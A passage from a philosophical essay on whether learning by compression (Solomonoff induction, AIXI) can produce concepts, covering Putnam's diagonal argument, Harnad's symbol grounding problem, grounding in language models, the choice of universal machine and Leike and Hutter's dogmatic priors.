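If both probabilities are exactly 1/2, the next bit is 0. Because p is computable, a program can generate the sequence, so the sequence is computable too. Yet p never assigns the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit at every step. A predictor that ran the program for the sequence would lose nothing.

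Take a predictor that estimates the next bit from the frequencies so far, after adding one to the count of each symbol. Construct a sequence by always choosing the bit the predictor considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. The predictor starts with equal probabilities, so the first bit is 0. It then gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so the second bit is 1. The counts are now equal again, so the third bit is 0, and the sequence continues 010101 forever. A child would soon see the pattern, but this predictor never does better than chance. If it were improved to detect alternation, the same construction would produce a different sequence that defeats it.

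A program that generates a sequence that defeats a given predictor needs little more than a copy of that predictor, so the sequence need not be very complex. Some complex sequences are easy to predict. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* describes a very simple predictor that succeeds on any sequence that eventually consists only of 0s, even if the earlier bits are extremely complex.

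Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, so Putnam's proof does not apply to it. A computer can only calculate successive approximations to each of its predictions, and we can't tell how close the latest one is. Sterkenburg points out that to make a prediction in time, one has to decide when to stop. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's construction defeats it.

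The construction does require an unusual environment, one that in effect contains a copy of the learner and never produces the outcome the learner considers more likely. Emeralds and planets don't behave like that, although an opponent in a game might. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect failure in any particular environment, but it rules out a computable method that needs no assumptions about its environment.

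### Does a restrictive bias have to consist of concepts?

Sterkenburg concludes that every actual learning method has a restrictive inductive bias, and that designers should ask what kinds of data suit their method. They still have to ask this if they are advised to approximate Solomonoff's predictor, because any computable method counts as an approximation of it for some choice of universal machine and limits on computation. The conclusion supports the presupposition view only if a restrictive bias must take the form of concepts, and there are counterexamples to that.

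One restrictive bias is a time limit. Consider a mixture of all programs that compute each bit of a sequence in at most a billion steps. The mixture is computable, though too large for any real computer to run, and the regret bound guarantees that it succeeds on every sequence such a program can produce. By Putnam's proof, it fails on some sequence that takes longer to compute. The time limit therefore restricts what the mixture can learn, even though the designer specified only a number of steps and no objects or properties.

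In practice, designers build biases into a neural network's architecture, for instance through convolution, as *From Priors to Predictions* (2025) describes. A detector that covers 3 by 3 pixels fits in 676 positions on an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Separate detectors for all these positions would need 6,084 adjustable numbers, while a convolutional layer uses the same nine everywhere. The layer has no variable for an edge or a face. A graph neural network is similarly biased towards explanations that involve relations between entities. The paper also cautions that being able to describe a bias with symbols does not show that the brain represents it that way.

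A defender of presupposition can answer that convolution builds in the idea of neighbouring positions, which is a spatial concept even if no symbol stands for it. This objection is fair, but it applies less well to a general preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who chose the parameters of an ordinary, fully connected network at random and looked at which logical functions it computed. Functions that a standard compression algorithm could describe briefly came up far more often than complex ones, even though nobody had specified which functions to favour. Sterkenburg warns against treating this tendency as the universal preference for simplicity, since it matches one kind of compression and will suit some data better than others.

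One can also translate any of these biases into a language. Every predictor corresponds to a code in which the sequences it assigns high probability have short descriptions, so every predictor has a vocabulary in this broad sense. But this is as true of a predictor with only a time limit as of one with a ready-made variable for ghosts, so it does not show that a designer must choose the concepts one by one.

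Some biases can be learned from experience. In a 2002 study by Smith and colleagues, 17-month-old children learned four new names for objects in weekly play sessions over seven weeks. Objects with the same name had the same shape but differed sharply in colour and material. By the end, the children expected other new names to go with shape too, while children who had not taken part did not. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) applied the same kind of training to small networks, varying the number of categories and the number of examples in each. A preference for shape can therefore be learned in one setting and serve as a starting assumption in the next. But the children still needed some earlier bias to notice shape, and the experimenters had chosen names that made shape the only reliable guide.

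## The case for grounding: Harnad's argument about symbols

The children in Smith's study could see and handle the objects they learned to name, but a computer program can process the same names without any such contact. On the grounding view, which Stevan Harnad set out in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the program's symbols would then not be about anything, however well it used them. The problem is what makes a symbol inside a machine stand for something in the world, even when nobody interprets it.

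### Symbol systems and the Chinese dictionary

Harnad's target was the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, as a computer does. He defined a symbol system by eight properties:

1. It contains arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules themselves consist of tokens.
4. The rules respond only to the shapes of the tokens, never to their meanings.
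5. They work by combining and recombining tokens.
6. Some tokens are atomic.
7. Others are strings of atomic tokens.
8. People can interpret the whole system systematically, for example by taking tokens to stand for objects and strings to describe situations.

A thermostat is not a symbol system, because no part of it contains the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", even though we can describe it as following that rule. Harnad thought that neural networks are not symbol systems either, because their patterns of connections do not combine and recombine according to formal rules.

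If the rules respond only to shapes, the symbols' meaning has to come from somewhere else. Harnad took this point from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined carrying out by hand a program that answers questions in Chinese. Searle knew no Chinese, so even if the answers satisfied native speakers, he would not understand them. He concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand them either. Harnad compared the symbols in such a computer to the words in a book, which have meaning only because readers interpret them.

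Harnad's own example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. In the difficult version, someone has to learn Chinese as a second language with only this dictionary, and every definition leads to more unknown characters. This may still be possible, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages from little more than the texts. Harnad attributed their success to their first language and their experience of the world. In the impossible version, the learner has to acquire Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone. If it defined "left" as the opposite of "right" and "right" as the opposite of "left", this learner could swap the two words throughout the book and never find a contradiction. Harnad held that a purely symbolic mind would be in the same position.

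Defenders of symbolic AI usually replied that one only has to connect the system to the world in the right way, with cameras and other devices. Harnad answered that making that connection is nearly the whole problem. A system that could already pick out the right objects from its sensory input would hardly need the definitions.

### Icons, categories and names

Harnad's solution starts from two abilities. Discrimination means telling whether two things differ, and by how much. Identification means giving the same response, such as the name "horse", to every member of a class.

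Harnad proposed that discrimination relies on iconic representations, internal copies that preserve the shape of what reaches the senses. A learner can compare two views of a horse by superimposing their icons and measuring the mismatch. Icons don't work for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another, with no visible boundary between horses and mules. The learner therefore also needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate members of a class from anything the learner might confuse with them.

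The learner attaches names to these categories and can then combine the names. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra can learn that "zebra" means a horse with stripes, and then identify one at first sight. The old words connect the new one to the world. Harnad argues that meaning requires names that a speaker can combine into statements, so an icon or a category has no meaning by itself, just as a camera image has none.

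Harnad accepts that some feature detectors may be innate, but he argues that most features "must be learned from experience" because evolution could hardly have anticipated every category a person might need. He suggested that a neural network could learn them from icons paired with feedback about the correct names. He does not claim that a designer must supply the concepts, so on this point he is much closer to Hutter than to Fodor. He disagrees with the emergence view about the data. The regret bound holds for any sequence of bits, whereas Harnad requires the learner's input to come from the objects that its symbols name.

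### Is an interaction history another Chinese dictionary?

A compressor treats an interaction history as a string of bits, and its programs respond only to the pattern of those bits. Johnston and Williams (2009), in *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem*, point out that Harnad's first seven properties describe any universal programming language, so only the eighth, systematic interpretability, sets his symbol systems apart. They classify a version of AIXI with limited program length and computing time as a system whose internal states need not have any interpretation. Harnad's definition may therefore not cover a compressor, but his dictionary example still raises a problem for it.

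Pierce and Kuipers's robot could have an exact mirror image in a mirror-image room. The motor signal that drives the right tread of one would drive the left tread of the other. If both robots sent the same commands, they would receive the same readings, so a compressor would produce the same program for both. But the command that turns one robot left would turn the other right. The history of commands and readings therefore doesn't determine which direction the program's variable stands for, just as the dictionary's definitions were not enough to tell "left" from "right".

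Someone who favours emergence can accept this and still answer Harnad. The programs are identical, but each robot has sensors and motors that connect it to its own room. Harnad calls the link between a category and its objects "purely causal". The objects affect the learner's senses, and a history of these interactions changes the learner. Both robots have such a link because the walls cause their wall sensors' readings, whereas a character in a dictionary is there only because somebody wrote it. The dictionary argument therefore applies to a compressed history stored as a file, but much less clearly to an agent still receiving data from its sensors.

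Searle would not have accepted this answer. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (Müller, 2015) reports that he thought cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese". Harnad disagrees, and argues in *Language writ large* (2025) that Searle could carry out a purely verbal machine's program but could not become a robot in the same way. Sensing and moving are physical processes, and carrying out a program does not reproduce them. If the sensors belong to the agent, its input bits are effects that the world produces inside it.

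Unlike someone reading a dictionary, the agent can also act to change what it observes next. If it treats some variable as its distance from a wall, it can move forward and see whether the variable falls and a collision follows. If its predictions fail, the program containing the variable loses weight. The variable can therefore be right or wrong without a human interpreter to judge it.

Harnad also considers action essential. The agent must be able to recognise the things its words refer to and do the right things with them. Full grounding would require it to pass what he calls T3, a version of the Turing test in which a robot's verbal and physical abilities are indistinguishable from a person's. The Pacman program, which relies on ready-made ghost bits, falls far short of this.

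### Recoding the inputs

Harnad's icons resemble what they copy, so similar objects produce similar icons. Digital codes often lack this property. Suppose a sensor reports distance as a whole number from 0 to 15, in four bits. In ordinary binary, the codes for 7 (0111) and 8 (1000) differ in every bit, while those for 7 and 15 (1111) differ in only one. Shuffling the sixteen codes at random would preserve even less of the original order.

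Johnston and Williams's formal definition of an icon helps to show what the shuffle changes. A set of representations is iconic if some computable measure of the distance between them, rdist, nearly matches the distance between their meanings, sdist:

$$|\mathrm{rdist}(i_1,i_2)-\mathrm{sdist}(m(i_1),m(i_2))|\le\varepsilon$$

Here m(i) is the meaning of the representation i, and ε is a margin of error. By this definition, the shuffled codes are still iconic, because a program can look up each code in a table, recover the two numbers and subtract one from the other. As with the scrambled camera, the shuffle only makes the program longer, here by the roughly 44 bits needed to specify the table.

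The agent does not have to try every possible table. If the robot moves slowly, its distance reading seldom changes by more than one unit at a time, so the next code is usually either the same one or the code for an adjacent distance. The agent can link the codes into a chain by tracking which ones follow each other. The chain alone does not show which end means "near", but the agent can find out by moving forward until it hits something.

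A defender of Harnad could object that the agent has to calculate a similarity that a real icon has physically. This difference matters when the recoding changes at every step. Suppose a cipher with a secret 128-bit key scrambles each reading differently. The regret bound rises by only 128 bits plus the length of the cipher's program. But if the cipher has no weakness, the agent may have to try up to 2^128 keys, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second. If the scrambling used fresh random bits every time, the readings would contain no information about distance. An ideal compressor therefore does not need analog shape if a computable rule can undo the recoding, but a real compressor may need it.

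### Does a universal prior count as built-in meaning?

Harnad allowed some innate feature detectors. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi (2005) set a stricter standard, which they call the zero semantical commitment condition. An agent must develop the meanings of its symbols from scratch. Its designers may not install any meanings in advance, and nobody who already understands the symbols may supply them later. The agent may have computational, perceptual and other resources, as long as none of them is semantic.

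Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and concluded that all violate the condition. They imagine an agent called PERC that watches its surroundings through a camera and is supposed to form the category "quadruped animal". If PERC's neural network learns from labelled examples, its trainers have supplied the category. If it learns without labels, it still needs built-in biases and feature detectors, and a person has to check whether the groups it finds make sense. They also ask how PERC could know that a particular horse represents all horses because it has four legs and not because it is white.

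Compression answers some of these objections. A compressor needs no labels, and it can check its groupings against the next percept. It will group animals by their legs rather than their colour if that saves more bits. This could happen, for instance, because four-legged animals also move alike, while white things have little else in common. The objection about built-in biases is more serious, since the universal prior is itself a built-in bias.

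The Solomonoff prior looks like one of the computational resources the condition permits, because it depends only on the length of programs. Taddeo and Floridi class the built-in biases of an unsupervised network as semantic, and they could say the same about a preference for short programs. But every learning algorithm prefers some generalisations to others. If all such preferences were semantic, the condition would rule out all learning, and there would be no point in permitting computational resources. A universal prior therefore satisfies any reasonable version of the condition, unless the universal machine already contains the concepts in question.

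AIXI has a further difficulty because its designer also decides what counts as reward. Müller argues that meaning requires goals, since an agent without goals cannot use a symbol successfully or unsuccessfully. But for Taddeo and Floridi, a standard of success that comes from a designer violates their condition. In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), they proposed a solution in which the first meanings are internal states that correlate with the agent's actions, and they said it needs no goals. Müller replies that a device without goals is no more an agent than a sunflower that turns towards the sun, and that a device with goals violates their condition. He concludes that no system can satisfy it. He thinks researchers should instead try to reproduce in machines the abilities that meaning gives people.

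### Can the words of a language model refer to anything?

Language models made this dispute more urgent because they learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. At first sight, they are in the same impossible position as Harnad's dictionary reader.

Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, which comes from learning to recognise and handle things, from indirect grounding, which comes from definitions. *Vector Grounding?* (Harnad, 2023) cites an analysis of dictionaries by Harnad and colleagues, which showed that a reader who had learned about a thousand words directly could learn all the others from their definitions. Knowing these words lets the reader get past circular definitions. If "line" and "mark" each appear in the other's definition, a reader who knows one of them from experience can work out the other. Harnad argues that blind people can learn a great deal about colour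 from descriptions because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience. A language model has not grounded any words this way. It can still help a person learn new words, as a dictionary can, because only the learner needs the grounding.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that these models have no access to the world except through human writing. They conclude that the models circumvent the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. Harnad replied in December 2025 with *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*. He accepts most of their account but prefers to call the circumvention cheating. He also objects that they reduce human contact with the world to receiving experience and leave out the ability to act on things.

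In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023; final version 2026) defend the opposite view, that some language models do have grounded internal states. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and argue that the dispute is only about referential grounding, which connects a representation to something in the world. They criticise Harnad for connecting words only to sensory representations. This is not quite fair, because his account also includes the causal path from objects to the senses.

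They derive two conditions for referential grounding from philosophical theories of how brains represent things. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution or learning must have selected the state because it carries that information. For example, certain neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and natural selection preserved them because detecting edges was useful. When an optical illusion makes these neurons respond to an edge that isn't there, they misrepresent the scene, and the response counts as an error because they were selected for detecting edges.

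Language models meet the first condition indirectly, since people who live in the world wrote the text. Similarly, most of us can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model to produce the answers that human judges prefer. If the judges prefer accurate answers, this training favours internal states that carry information about the facts, and an answer's accuracy depends on the world as well as on patterns in text.

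More tentatively, they argue from compression that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. Suppose text describes 1,000 situations, each in 100 different ways, and a model must predict a second description of a situation from the first. A table pairing each of the 100,000 sentences with every possible sentence would have ten billion entries. A model that first identifies the situation and then chooses a sentence for it needs only two lists of 100,000 entries each. This compression favours internal states that track situations. So far, the evidence for such states is clearest in restricted domains such as board games.

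Harnad replied to their first version in 2023, writing that the numbers inside a neural network are still symbols and that grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down". The uranium example supports him as much as it supports his opponents. It shows that a speaker can learn one word, or thousands, through other people. But everyone who talks about uranium has handled many other things, so the example cannot show that a system could learn every word that way. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that these models differ substantially from living things because they depend completely on other people's contact with the world. Their case therefore depends mainly on the selection condition. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved.

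By these two conditions, an agent that compresses its own interaction history has a stronger claim to grounding than a language model. Its percepts come directly from its environment, and learning keeps the programs whose variables help to predict them. But it is less clear what those variables represent. In the Pacman program, one might represent the ghost, or only the next value of the bit that indicates the ghost. Coelho Mollo and Millière face the same difficulty with next-word prediction, which is why they put more weight on training for factual accuracy.

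Such variables need not match ours. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model might track features of the world that matter for prediction or control but correspond to no human concept. A reader objected that their conditions also seem to apply to a simple industrial controller, whose settings engineers choose because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can probably accept this, since they hold that quite simple systems can have meaningful internal states and do not equate meaning with understanding.

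### Meaning and capacity

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to separate meaning from ability. Someone fills an untrained network with random numbers that happen to match those of a trained language model. The two networks would give the same answers to every question, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only the trained one would have meaningful internal states, because the other has no history of selection. If they are right, no test of performance can establish that a system's states have meaning. Harnad ties meaning more closely to ability, specifically the abilities of a robot. He grants that GPT-4 can do astonishing things with words but denies that it understands them.

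People have often used Harnad's argument to support a second claim, that ungrounded systems will be less capable. In 1990 Harnad suggested that the lack of grounding might explain the limited success of symbolic AI. Johnston and Williams made this claim testable by asking whether a purely symbolic system could solve problems that seem to demand real understanding, such as saying which letter an upside-down M resembles, without being given the answers in advance.

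In its narrow form, the claim concerns only systems in which every part has a systematic interpretation. Language models are not symbol systems in Harnad's 1990 sense, so they do not refute it. A broader form would hold that no system can reason or converse at a human level without its own sensory and physical contact with the world. Recent evidence counts against this broader claim. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) cites work in which language models passed the Turing test. By late 2026, such models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and as agents they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Harnad acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT did far better than he would have expected. He suggested that regularities in language itself help to explain this, such as the way sentences,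 across very large amounts of text, tend to resemble the structure of what they describe.

These achievements do not show what text alone can teach, because recent models also learn from images, use tools and receive feedback on their work, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note. But the achievements do make it hard to maintain that the models merely repackage existing human writing. Floridi and colleagues call a model's output sound if an ideally informed person could draw every statement in it from reliable human content. A new proof meets that standard only if that person could have discovered it.

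Ma and Narayanan go further than Harnad's other critics by separating prediction from the rest of intelligence. They take the fluency of language models as evidence that a system can predict without grounding, although Coelho Mollo and Millière would deny that those models are ungrounded. Ma and Narayanan think an agent does need grounding to have goals, understand causes and learn from experience. It must be able to tell better states from worse ones and find out what its actions change. A digital environment with consistent rules can make both possible, so the agent needs no body. They imagine, for example, a language model that earns money online by selling code and data services, and learns which of its methods pay best.

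Solomonoff's predictor would have only the first of these abilities, while AIXI could acquire the others through its actions and rewards. Harnad would still ask whether such an agent could recognise and handle an apple. Ma and Narayanan reply that an agent in a digital environment does not need to. They add that some systems have learned about gravity from visual input alone, but concede that having a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition.

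## Does the choice of universal machine bring concepts in?

A preference for short programs is free of built-in meaning only if the universal machine does not already contain the concepts in question. A universal machine can run every program and still have a one-word instruction for "ghost", and the formulas for K(x), M(x) and AIXI work as well with that machine as with any other. Defenders of the emergence view respond with a theorem, and much of the dispute is about how far the theorem applies.

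### The invariance theorem

*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) restates Solomonoff's definition of a universal machine. A machine U is universal if, for every other machine V, there is a fixed string v that makes U behave like V. When U receives v followed by any program, it does what V would do with that program alone. The string v is a translator, and it does the same job as an interpreter in ordinary computing, which lets one programming language run programs written in another.

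Let p be the shortest program that makes V print x, so that its length is K_V(x). If U receives v followed by p, it prints x too. U may have a shorter program for x, but its shortest one cannot be longer than this:

$$K_U(x)\;\le\;\ell(v)+K_V(x)$$

If V is also universal, it has a translator w for U, and the same argument gives K_V(x) ≤ ℓ(w) + K_U(x). So for every x, the two complexities differ by at most the length of the longer translator. This is the invariance theorem. If both translators take 1,000 bits and a history has a complexity of ten million bits on one machine, its complexity on the other differs by at most 0.01%.

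### A machine made to fit one string

The theorem fixes the two machines first and then lets x vary. Sterkenburg points out that the reverse order gives no such comfort: for a given x, the difference between two machines chosen afterwards can be as large as one likes. Markus Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives an example. (He is not the Müller of the grounding debate.) Toss a coin a million times and call the result s. On an ordinary machine, U_nice, the probability of s is almost certainly about 2^-1,000,000. Now define another machine:

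$$U_{\text{bad}}(0)=s,\qquad U_{\text{bad}}(1y)=U_{\text{nice}}(y)$$

U_bad is universal because it can run any U_nice program if a 1 is added to the front. But it prints s whenever its first input bit is 0, so it gives s a probability of at least 1/2.

The same trick works for concepts. Let c be some odd concept that takes 5,000 bits to define on U_nice. The machine U_c behaves like U_nice if the first input bit is 1, and has c as a built-in instruction if the first bit is 0. Suppose two hypotheses both reproduce an agent's whole history. One uses ordinary terms and takes 200 bits on U_nice. The other uses c and takes 50 bits on top of the definition, or 5,050 in all. On U_nice, the ordinary hypothesis has 2^4,850 times as much weight as the other. On U_c, counting the first bit, the lengths are 201 and 51 bits, so the hypothesis with c has 2^150 times as much weight.

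If the two hypotheses predict different next observations, the choice of machine determines which one the agent predicts, as the choice of vocabulary did with green and grue.

Such a machine exists for every finite history and every computable concept. A designer could use one to give an agent the concept of a ghost and still truthfully say that the agent started from a universal prior.

### The search for a natural machine

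Rathmanner and Hutter regard these machines as pathological, since nobody could build U_bad without already knowing s. They would allow only natural machines, which do not make intuitively complex strings look simple. They suggest assembly language, the instructions that a processor carries out directly, as a fairly neutral standard. If someone invents a programming language with a built-in name for s, the name saves nothing in assembly, because the compiled program still has to contain s. But engineers design processors for particular purposes. Many chips now have single instructions for steps of the AES cipher that would need several instructions on a simpler machine.

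Under their more formal criterion, a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. U_bad fails this test because its interpreter on U_nice must include the million bits of s. But there is no agreed reference machine, and Rathmanner and Hutter admit that looking for the most natural one would be circular. They add that choosing a machine amounts to choosing how to encode programs as strings, and that people may find it easier to recognise a natural encoding. In 2009, Hutter called identifying natural machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

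Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine. A machine can in effect turn into another one with each bit it reads. For example, U_bad behaves exactly like U_nice once it has read a 1. A stream of random bits therefore produces a random walk among universal machines. The walk can get from U_bad to U_nice in one step, but it gets from U_nice to U_bad only if the random bits spell out s, so one might expect it to spend most of its time at natural machines. If the share of time spent at each machine converged, these shares (a "stationary distribution") would weight the machines in a way that depends on nobody's choice.

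Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on. The machine M_i reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary reference machine, and otherwise it turns into M_{i+1}. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at M_1, 1/4 at M_2 and 1/8 at M_3, so the chance of never leaving it is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-i}\right)\approx 0.289$$

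A walk that starts at M_1 can therefore drift away for good, and the shares never settle.

A second proof shows why a better-designed walk would not help. Any computable one-to-one recoding of strings, such as swapping every 0 and 1, can be applied to the output of every machine. The recoded machines simulate one another in the same pattern as before, so the walk cannot favour a machine over its recoded twin. Müller found smaller sets of machines that have stationary distributions, but recoding turns each of these sets into another that is equally good. He concludes that "There is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence", because somebody always has to decide which strings stand for which objects. In an artificial agent, the interface's designer makes this decision, for example by choosing the codes that a sensor sends for different distances.

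Recent proposals are more modest. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers only a partial answer to Hutter's problem: if some class of machines is especially suited to induction, that class cannot allow arbitrary weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that researchers agree on one simple machine as a "Schelling point", an option people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Each researcher would put their favourite language and background knowledge into a separate string, called an oracle, which programs can consult. The paper notes that one could equally well build a finite oracle into the machine. A ready-made ghost variable would therefore affect predictions in the same way in either place, but in the oracle everyone could see it and count its bits.

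Agreeing on a universal machine would let everyone measure description length by the same standard, but it would not make the machine neutral. Sterkenburg remarks that arguments for a particular machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias.

### Long-run agreement and Neth's dilemma

Even if no universal machine is best, the choice might stop mattering as data accumulate. Rathmanner and Hutter say that it affects only predictions from short histories, and that one can lengthen a history by putting all relevant scientific knowledge in front of it. That would reduce the machine's influence, but it would also give the agent the concepts of human science. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts a result as a prediction of its theory only if it holds on every universal machine. For example, after a long enough run of 1s, another 1 is very likely on any of them.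 A claim about which concepts an agent will have after ten thousand observations would not count, because that depends on the machine.

The mathematical basis for long-run agreement is a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962. If two priors give probability zero to exactly the same events, then with probability 1 under either prior, their predictions about the whole future converge as the data grow. Solomonoff priors for different machines meet this condition once they are adjusted to be proper probabilities, because each gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it.

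Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders cannot combine this reply with their answer to another objection, that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. They answer that computable approximations will do. But by Putnam's diagonal argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, and then the Blackwell-Dubins theorem no longer applies to them.

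Neth illustrates this with two computable predictors. One treats every sequence as a series of fair coin tosses, so it gives an endless run of 0s a probability of zero. The other gives that run a probability of 1. After a million 0s, the first still gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, while the second still gives it 1. Neth also cites a result by Nielsen and Stewart. If one prior gives a positive probability to something that another gives a probability of zero, the first must also give a positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

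Any computable predictor, even the coin-tossing one, counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's under some universal machine. Sterkenburg's method is to build a machine that has a short code for this predictor and makes the codes of all others longer than the approximation's limits allow. The approximation then consists only of this predictor. Raising the limits would bring in others, but every real computation has some limit.

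Neth discusses two replies a defender could make. The first is that the approximations are only tools for calculating, and the agent's true prior is still Solomonoff's. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have a prior it cannot compute. The second is to accept only approximations that exclude the same sequences, which restores agreement but gives up the goal of detecting every computable pattern.

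An emergence theorist can accept that second option. Suppose two versions of the Pacman program's predictor put different positive weights on the same suffix trees. Their predictions would still come to agree, because each version would give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. Their designers would have to share a hypothesis language with known limits, but not a list of concepts.

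### Why acting makes a bad machine worse

By the regret bound, choosing a bad machine instead of a good one adds at most the length of a program that translates between the two to a predictor's loss. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no comparable guarantee, because its actions determine which evidence it receives.

Their main construction needs only two actions. Imagine an agent in a room with one door. At every step it can stay or go through the door. Staying pays a reward of 0.3 per step. Going would in fact pay 1 per step from then on, but the agent has never tried it. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, which has learnt from the history that staying pays 0.3. Leike and Hutter add an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent stays, and pays 0 forever once it has gone through the door. They then define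 a new mixture:

$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ε is a small number, say 0.1. Every computable environment keeps some weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is still a universal mixture. The two weights are 0.5 and 0.05, which need not add up to 1 in such a mixture. In relative terms, ν has a share of 10/11 and ξ has 1/11. Since no reward exceeds 1, the agent compares

$$V(\text{go})\;\le\;\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot 0+\tfrac{1}{11}\cdot 1\approx 0.09\qquad\text{with}\qquad V(\text{stay})=0.3$$

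and stays. A million steps later, nothing has changed. Both ν and ξ have given the same probability to everything the agent has seen, so their shares are still 10/11 and 1/11. Only going through the door could produce evidence against ν, and the agent will not go as long as it expects more than ε from staying.

The agent compresses its history well throughout, but it never forms concepts for what lies behind the door, because nothing in its history requires them.

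One can build such a "dogmatic prior" around any computable policy. In a game that gives one point for each correctly predicted bit, it could make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. If AIXI cares only about its next reward, the threat has no effect and AIXI does predict well.

The short-interpreter test may not exclude a dogmatic machine. By Leike and Hutter's figures, programs for the original machine become only about -log2 ε bits longer on the dogmatic one, which is 4 bits in this example. In the other direction, the translator must encode the original machine, the policy and ε, and a policy such as "always stay" has a very short description. Leike and Hutter still consider the machine unnatural, and suggest using examples like it to test future definitions of naturalness.

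They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a lifetime of m steps and two actions. The prior's machine first reads m random bits, then swaps the agent's action for the other one at every step where the bit is 1. Averaged over all strings of m bits, the agent's choices don't affect what it will observe, so every policy looks equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that stops a version of AIXI with limited computing time from taking any action.

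Extra exploration can free an agent from a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Eventually, the agent in the room would draw a hypothesis on which going is worthwhile. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum whichever machine the designer chose. However, it has to try actions that the agent considers very likely to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. If ν were the true environment, the agent would lose all its future reward after a single experiment.

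### What the emergence theorist has to concede

A universal prior is not neutral, because it depends on the choice of universal machine. Hutter's list of ingredients does not specify a machine, and nobody has found an argument that singles one out. In any finite history, the choice affects which concepts have short enough descriptions to be useful. An agent that acts also needs an exploration policy, which a universal prior does not guarantee.

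The invariance theorem also limits what a machine can bring in, though. Rearranged, it reads

$$\ell(v)\;\ge\;K_U(x)-K_V(x)$$

Suppose the definition of a concept takes 5,000 bits on an ordinary machine U and one bit on another machine V. An interpreter that lets U imitate V must then be at least 4,999 bits long. If a designer chooses a machine that has a 500-bit interpreter in some ordinary language, no definition can be more than 500 bits shorter on that machine than in that language. People may disagree about which languages are ordinary, but anyone who suspects that a machine has the concept of a ghost built in can write an interpreter for that machine in a language they trust. If the interpreter is shorter than the concept's definition in that language, the concept is not built in.

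The emergence claim therefore still holds for concepts whose definitions are much longer than the interpreter. If an agent with a small machine comes to use such a concept, most of the information in it must have come from somewhere else. But a short concept could have been built into the machine. In the earlier example, the preference for green over grue amounted to 15 bits, which a 500-bit interpreter could easily contain.

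## How can compression produce a new variable?

If most of the information in a long concept comes from the data, some procedure must move it from the data into the agent's description. Researchers have developed several, and most are simple enough to follow by hand. They differ in the kind of variable they can create and in what the designer has to supply.

### Counting: two-part codes and sufficient statistics

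Suppose a string of 1,000 bits contains 300 ones in no particular order. Writing it out takes 1,000 bits. It is cheaper to state the number of ones first, and then to say which of the strings with that many ones this is. The number lies between 0 and 1,000, so it takes about 10 bits. Picking out one string from all those with 300 ones takes

$$\log_2\binom{1000}{300}\approx 876\text{ bits}$$

The total is about 886 bits, which saves 114. The input was only individual bits, but the description contains a quantity that can't be read from any single bit.

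Stating the count doesn't always shorten the description. With 500 ones, the second part alone takes about 995 bits, so the total is 1,005. The description gets shorter only if there are fewer than about 460 ones or more than about 540. A fair coin would produce a count that far from 500 about once in a hundred attempts, so the variable usually appears only when the coin is actually biased.

This is an example of a two-part code. The first part describes a set S that contains the string x, and the second gives the position of x in that set. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* states the general relation:

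$$K(x)\;\le\;K(S)+\log_2|S|+O(1)$$

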